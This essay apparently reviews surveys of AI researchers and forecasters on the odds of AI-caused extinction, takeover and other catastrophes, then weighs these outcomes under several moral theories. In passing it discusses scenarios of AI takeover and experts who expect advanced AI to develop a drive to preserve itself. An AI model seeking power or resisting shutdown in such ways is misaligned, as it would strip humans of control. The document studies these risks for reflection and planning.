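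A team at University College London avoided asking about extinction in its survey of AI researchers. Of the 4,260 surveyed in the summer of 2024, 54% said AI had more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). The survey also included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", as worded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* reports that only 3% named existential risk. But the most common answer, malicious use, got only 11%. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

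AI Impacts carried out another survey in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in a comment on AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), but they don't seem to have appeared. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions differ too much to tell.

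In November 2026 Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models learned from human writing that includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Earlier forecasts

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts, according to Hadshar. They made forecasts in four stages, with a chance to discuss them and change their minds. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates for AI causing human extinction by 2100:

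- superforecasters: 0.38%
- experts on nuclear and biological risks: 2%
- AI experts: 3%
- experts on existential risk in general: 4.75%

Individuals differed much more than groups. The middle 90% of non-zero answers ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

A 2021 survey asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which kind of AI catastrophe was most likely, and 75 replied. They were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios and "other". One was the scenario Bostrom made famous, in which a single superintelligence suddenly takes over, and two others involved AI systems gaining influence more gradually. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other".

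Hardly any respondents thought all five scenarios were about equally likely, although the overall results give that impression. About 77% gave a probability of 5% or less to at least one scenario, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The same respondents put the chance that AI would ever cause an existential catastrophe at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. They were told to count any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this technically includes a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. By the same logic, it could include permanent stagnation caused by a ban on AI.

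Another survey that year, with 44 respondents from a similar set of organisations, asked about the narrower danger that AI systems would not do what the people deploying them intended, leaving the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median estimate was 30%, three times the figure for the broader danger. The higher figure may partly reflect who answered. Of those who named an employer, 19% worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with 2% in the larger survey, and the median answer among the institute's respondents was 70%. The answer options may also have mattered, since the larger survey offered fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%.

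### Why the figures can't be lined up

Even a perfectly consistent person would give these surveys very different answers. Suppose that a forecaster sees a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 and, like Greenblatt, a 25% chance that everyone dies if it happens. If the deaths come quickly, the chance of extinction by this route is

25% × 25% ≈ 6%.

In the other 19%, some people survive the takeover. Suppose the forecaster divides this into a 6% chance that the takeover kills more than a tenth of humanity and a 13% chance that it kills fewer. The forecaster also gives a 5% chance that people use AI to set up a permanent world dictatorship without mass killing, and a 4% chance that an AI-related disaster, such as an engineered plague, kills more than a tenth of humanity but civilisation recovers.

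| Question | This forecaster's answer | Median answers in the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 6% | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% (2022) |
| Will an AI-related catastrophe kill over 10% of people by 2100? | 6% + 6% + 4% = 16% | LEAP experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (2026) |
| Will extinction or permanent disempowerment happen by 2100? | 25% + 5% = 30% | AI safety leaders 25% (2026) |
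| Will AI ever cause extinction or permanent disempowerment? | 30% or more | AI researchers 5% (2023) |

A newspaper could accurately report this forecaster's view as either a 6% risk or a 30% risk, so a high estimate of "doom" is compatible with a low estimate of extinction. The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI, so strictly the forecaster's answer should also include the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, wipes out humanity.

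"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) gives the threshold as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. LEAP's much lower estimate, 1% by 2030, is for a catastrophe that kills over 800 million people.

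Other differences are real disagreements. The superforecasters and AI experts of 2022 answered the same question, and their medians differed by a factor of eight. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%, as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5%, even if progress is rapid. Hubinger's event is more extreme and has an earlier deadline, so his figure should be lower than theirs, and differences in definition can't explain why it is higher.

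Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. Nobody can calculate such figures from past cases, so it is a mistake to treat them as measurements. Still, with numbers it is easier to see when two people disagree, or when one person's beliefs are inconsistent, than with words like "possible" or "unlikely".

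### Why experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. But the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30% when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a major fall in population and very low well-being. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage.

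The groups expect advanced AI at different times. The summit's respondents gave a median of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of jobs, including physical ones. LEAP's experts thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median date if that happens was 2050. Their definition left out physical work. But within the summit group, the correlation between a person's date and estimate of the risk was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

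People also disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that had no goals of its own and that people could always switch off. Others saw it as an agent that would probably develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group wanted AGI sooner and thought people overstated catastrophic risks.

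Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power. Among respondents familiar with research on supervising AI more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest.

This is weak evidence that learning the arguments changes minds. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that supported the study. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was only −0.23. Field also asked everyone to read one of four short passages, three of which warned about advanced technology and one of which was an ordinary news story.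 Opinions barely changed whichever passage people read.

The LEAP panellists' written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about how society would respond. Most agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity. Forecasters can doubt the largest disasters and still expect AI to cause serious harm. The panel's superforecasters put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, above the experts' 62%.

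It isn't obvious which group's estimates to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within a few years. AI researchers know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the politics involved. Specialists in existential risk have thought about the question longest, but many chose their work because they were already worried. None of these groups has a record of predicting events like human extinction, and no one would survive to verify a correct forecast of it.

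### Outcomes that hardly anyone has forecast

Forecasters prefer events that somebody can recognise when they happen, which rules out much of what could go wrong in the long run. Nobody can confirm that a dictatorship or a period of stagnation is permanent until civilisation ends. Respondents to the digital minds survey judged whether total welfare would be negative, not how likely an s-risk was. Forecasts about emulations cover whether they will arrive before other AI, but not whether their economy would be bad. MacAskill's 35% for stagnation is for slow growth this century. LEAP's 20% chance that the panel won't agree that AGI exists by 2100 doesn't measure the chance of permanent stagnation either, since AGI could arrive soon after.

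Permanent loss of control with survivors seems more likely than extinction, because an AI takeover might well spare some people and because people could also lose control to a dictator or by gradually handing over their work to AI. Someone who agrees with Soares that an indifferent AI would kill everyone should consider extinction more likely, unless they think dictatorship or a gradual handover is quite likely.

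Extinction seems more likely than permanent stagnation. Even MacAskill's illustrative numbers imply only a 3.5% chance of a stagnation lasting ten thousand years, and a permanent one would be less likely still. An economy dominated by emulations also looks less likely than extinction to anyone who takes AI takeover seriously, since forecasters gave only a 3% chance that emulations would come before AGI. A superforecaster who puts AI-caused extinction at 0.38% could reasonably reverse that order.

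Astronomical suffering is the hardest outcome to assign a probability. Its worst forms are probably less likely than extinction, but suffering on that scale could also occur in a future that is good overall, and nobody has asked forecasters how likely that is.

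## How different moral views rank the outcomes

An unlikely outcome can still deserve more attention than a likely one if it would be much worse. Whether astronomical suffering is that much worse than extinction depends on a person's moral views, and so does whether a contented em economy is a catastrophe at all. Each outcome covers many possible futures, so the comparison needs definite examples:

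- Extinction: AI kills everyone within a few years, and no conscious minds come afterwards.
- Comfortable disempowerment: AI keeps people healthy and rich on Earth and uses the rest of the universe for something worthless.
- Astronomical suffering: miserable minds fill many star systems, with hardly any happy ones among them.
- A contented em economy: vast numbers of ems lead modest lives that they are glad to have, and living humans keep their property.
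- Permanent stagnation: life goes on much as it does today until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

| Moral view | Worst of the five | Permanent stagnation | Contented em economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Astronomical suffering | Almost as bad as extinction | Far better than stagnation |
| Only people who will exist anyway count | Extinction | Bad because living people miss out on better medicine and more wealth | Acceptable, since living people keep what they have |
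| The Asymmetry | Astronomical suffering | Bad, because miserable lives keep beginning | Neutral, apart from any miserable ems |
| Suffering-focused ethics | Astronomical suffering | Far better than astronomical suffering, but worse than an empty world on strict versions | Depends on how many ems suffer, and how badly |
| Loyalty to the human project | Extinction or astronomical suffering | A serious loss, though much of the project goes on | Good if ems carry on human culture |

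### Total utilitarianism

Total utilitarians judge a future by adding up all the happiness in it and subtracting all the suffering. Their best argument is impartiality. A toothache in a million years will hurt as much as one today, and a happy afternoon will feel as good, so it is hard to see why the date of either should matter.

For total utilitarians, stagnation is a disaster because a civilisation that never leaves Earth forgoes nearly all the happy lives it could have had. The em economy does much better. Suppose the same resources could support ten billion people with a welfare of 50 each, or a trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each. The people's total is 500 billion and the ems' total is a trillion, so total utilitarians should prefer the ems. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers think it refutes total utilitarianism.

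One way to avoid it is to subtract a critical level from each life's welfare before adding up the total. If that level is 2, the people's total is 480 billion and the ems' total is minus one trillion, although every em is glad to be alive. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that such a view can also give a negative value to a future of happy but very short-lived digital beings. Hanson's spurs, which end after a few hours' work, might be an example if each counts as a separate life.

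Another objection is that if value grows in proportion to resources, some extreme gambles are worth taking. In an essay in the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, with hardly any suffering. On that assumption, this utopia is vastly worse than a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Few people would accept that gamble on humanity's behalf. A total utilitarian can reply that people have poor intuitions about huge numbers, which is true, but the gamble still looks reckless after allowing for that.

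### People who will exist anyway, and the Asymmetry

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) illustrates this with a traveller who can either fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to another planet and help a thousand miserable beings who already live there. Many people would help the thousand.

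On the strictest person-affecting view, only people who will exist whatever we do matter morally. Extinction is then terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the loss of later generations adds nothing to the harm. In Parfit's comparison, a war that kills everyone is only slightly worse than one that kills 99% of people. Comfortable disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI but live well, may be the best of the five outcomes, since it makes living people healthy and rich. The distant future can still matter on this view. Bostrom points out that with mature technology, people might live for as long as their resources lasted, so someone alive today could have a personal stake in how a civilisation uses its resources over billions of years.

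The main objection is that this view also ignores future misery. If an AI creates a trillion minds and tortures them, their suffering does not count on this view, because they would not have existed otherwise. Large decisions also affect who meets whom and which children they have. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed if we had chosen differently, so the view would allow us to ignore nearly all the harm we do to them.

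The Asymmetry avoids this. It is the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. It matches many people's view that a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but has a strong reason not to have one whose life would be nothing but agony.

A large population will almost certainly include some miserable lives. If happy lives count for nothing, a future with 10^35 happy people and one miserable one is worse than a future with nobody in it. Stagnation would also be worse than painless extinction, because a world like ours would go on producing miserable lives for up to a billion years. A defender of this view can say that happy lives make up for miserable ones but are not a reason to create anybody. That avoids the worst result, but it is odd that happiness should have value only when there is misery to offset.

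### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Some of its supporters accept the Asymmetry, while others think happiness has value but extreme suffering matters much more.

Their strongest argument appeals to what extreme suffering is like. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Magnus Vinding asks the reader to imagine walking past a house where someone is being tortured and could be saved at no risk. Hardly anything would seem more important. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a choice between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. Many people would refuse the torture. Those who accept it are at least compensated, whereas a digital mind that suffers in an otherwise happy galaxy gets nothing in return.

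In another of the group's examples, a thousand Buddhist monks are meditating in complete contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but someone could release a gas that would make them ecstatic until then. Doing so might be nice, but it doesn't seem urgent. Turning a thousand people's mild pain into agony, by contrast, would obviously be dreadful.

We can't tell from the example of the monks whether their contentment is worth more than unconsciousness, because they already have something good. People who enjoy their lives generally think contentment is worth more.

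The strongest objection to views that focus on reducing suffering is that, on a strict version, it would be an improvement if everyone died painlessly in their sleep. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Lukas Gloor concludes that people who mainly want to reduce suffering have little reason to work on preventing extinction from causes such as nuclear war, and admits that this is counterintuitive. But he thinks they should not try to make extinction more likely. They also have duties to other people, most of whom want humanity to continue, and both sides do better if they cooperate. AI-caused extinction is also a poor way to prevent suffering, because the AI might settle space and create minds that suffer.

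Gloor compares four futures of equal length: today's world continuing, a small paradise on Earth, a paradise across many galaxies, and astronomical suffering. For people who mainly value happiness, the largest gap is between the small paradise and the vast one. For people who mainly want to prevent suffering, the largest gap is between astronomical suffering and the other three. The two groups disagree most about a vast paradise in which 1% of lives are constantly miserable. The first group ranks it close to a perfect paradise, while the strictest members of the second rank it well below today's world. Those members would also rank an interstellar em economy well below today's world if 1% of its workers were miserable.

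### The human project and self-government

Some people value more than happiness and the absence of suffering. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 proposed basing ethics on a commitment to the future of humanity as a "vast project". People inherit unfinished work from earlier generations, such as the search for knowledge, the attempt to build a just society and their own artistic traditions, and they hope their grandchildren will continue it. Adams thought we owe this project some loyalty. This explains why extinction can seem tragic even to someone unmoved by the number of people who will never be born.

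Stagnation would end the search for new knowledge, but people could still make art, raise families and improve their laws. Ems would remember human lives and might carry on human traditions, unless competition eroded them. The main objection is that loyalty to a project can be parochial. Alien or artificial minds might build a wiser and happier civilisation than ours, and it would be strange to call that worthless because they hadn't inherited our traditions. It is also unclear how long the project has to last. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites as a dissenter, argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

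People who value self-government have more reason than others do to fear comfortable disempowerment. They should also dislike an emulation economy that nobody can regulate, even if its workers are content. Their best argument is that a person managed for her own good has lost something, even if she never notices. But self-governing societies have also chosen to keep slaves and run factory farms, so anyone who puts self-government above everything else has to accept whatever suffering voters permit.

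### How bad suffering has to be

A simple calculation shows how much these disagreements matter in practice. Give a flourishing future a value of +100, extinction 0 and astronomical suffering −X. Suppose that extinction has a 10% chance and astronomical suffering is a hundredth as likely, at 0.1%. If humanity flourishes whenever someone prevents a disaster, preventing extinction is worth

10% × 100 = 10,

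and preventing astronomical suffering is worth

0.1% × (100 + X).

The second figure is larger only if X is more than 9,900.

If the bad future contains as much suffering as the good one contains happiness, a total utilitarian who weighs the two equally would set X at 100, far below 9,900. X reaches 9,900 only if a unit of suffering matters 99 times as much as a unit of happiness. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, call this sort of ratio a person's normative exchange rate. Many suffering-focused people would accept a rate of 99 or more, and some think that no amount of happiness makes up for torture. On the strictest views, a flourishing future is no better than an empty one, so its value is 0 rather than +100, and any X above zero is enough.

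The threshold also depends heavily on the probabilities. X has to exceed 900 if astronomical suffering is a tenth as likely as extinction, and 999,900 if it is a ten-thousandth as likely. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth, so two people with the same values could reasonably choose different priorities.

The same scale illustrates Bostrom's theoretical point that one catastrophe can be beneficial by preventing a worse one. If the future were otherwise certain to have a value of −X, extinction would raise that value to 0.

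### Maxipok and the value of survival

The calculation assumed that a surviving humanity flourishes. A similar assumption underlies maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. He contrasts this with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since we can never completely rule out extinction, maximin would have us assume that it is coming and enjoy the time we have left.

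Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. MacAskill thinks this overlooks most of what is at stake. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving future will on average be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would add

20% × 10% = 2%

of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add

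80% × 90% = 72%,

which is 36 times as much. Raising the average surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

Why might survivors do so badly? Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that one serious mistake spoils it. People might abolish poverty but mistreat digital minds, for example, or give them rights but let a few owners claim all the other stars. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth

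0.5^5 ≈ 3%

of the maximum. This depends on the factors multiplying. If they added up instead, the average would be 50%. A society might also discover its mistakes and correct them, as many societies did with slavery.

MacAskill concedes that it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve the futures in which humanity survives, and calls this the strongest argument against trying to do so. The factor of 36 comes from comparing complete solutions to the two problems, which nobody can achieve. If a year's work on extinction could measurably lower the risk, but a year's work on values had no predictable effect on what people value in the year 3000, the work on extinction would be better.

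*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, gives a case in which following maxipok leads to the wrong choice. In this case, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its lasting authoritarianism would make the future 5% less valuable. On the scale above, the future has an expected value of 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet someone following maxipok would choose the government because it makes survival certain.

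Maxipok would be a safe rule if nearly all futures were either excellent or close to worthless. Bostrom has suggested that many good-enough civilisations would gradually approach the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Groups with different values might also divide up space, making some regions wonderful and others worthless, so the future's total value could fall anywhere in between.

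A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, objected that most lock-ins with predictable effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok already covers. This is a good objection to the claim that maxipok leaves out bad futures with survivors. If a typical surviving future is permanently stuck at 10% of its potential, it is a flawed realization in Bostrom's terms. But a permanent loss of 5% isn't drastic enough to be a catastrophe, so the objection doesn't undermine the example of the world government.

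The less we expect a surviving future to be worth, the more important it becomes to prevent suffering rather than extinction. If a surviving future is worth 10 instead of 100, preventing astronomical suffering matters more than preventing extinction once X exceeds 990. MacAskill gives suffering four to ten times the weight of happiness to allow for moral uncertainty. With a weight of ten, a future as full of suffering as the best one is of happiness would have an X of 1,000, just over the threshold. He still suspects that improving good futures is generally the higher priority, partly because reliable ways to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering are so hard to find.

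### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Most people find something plausible in several of these views. An obvious response is to average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct, but the views don't share a unit of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with a gamble:

- The cautious option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction.
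- The gamble has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

If all views agree on the size of the gap between extinction and the best future, the gamble looks far worse than extinction, because some views limit how good a future can be but not how bad. If the views agree instead on how bad a given amount of suffering is, the gap between extinction and the best future is much larger on views that don't limit goodness, and the gamble looks far better than the cautious option. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know which way of comparing the views is right.

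Bostrom recommends keeping options open because our present ideas about value may be badly confused. He argues that we should try to leave the future to wiser and more capable people. They could still end humanity if they concluded that it should end, but nobody can reverse extinction. By this argument, even someone who suspects that the future will be bad has a reason to favour survival.

The reply in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* is that the people in the worst futures will not be wise, or will not be in charge. Suppose that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −200. With no way to stop the bad futures, the expected value is

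(60% × 100) − (40% × 200) = −20.

If people could always stop a bad future, the value of survival would be +60. If they could stop only one bad future in ten, it would be −12, and survival would still be worse than extinction. They would have to stop a quarter of the bad futures for survival to be no worse than extinction. A misaligned AI or a cruel dictator would be unlikely to give them the chance. One commenter added that people in control might choose badly, for instance by accepting enormous suffering for the sake of even more happiness, or by punishing their enemies forever.

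The reply is convincing about futures that are already locked in. It is weaker about futures in which people keep control but start with bad values, because those people might still change their minds. Survival therefore preserves options only if nobody closes them off afterwards. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests ways to keep them open, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties on digital minds that lapse unless governments renew them.
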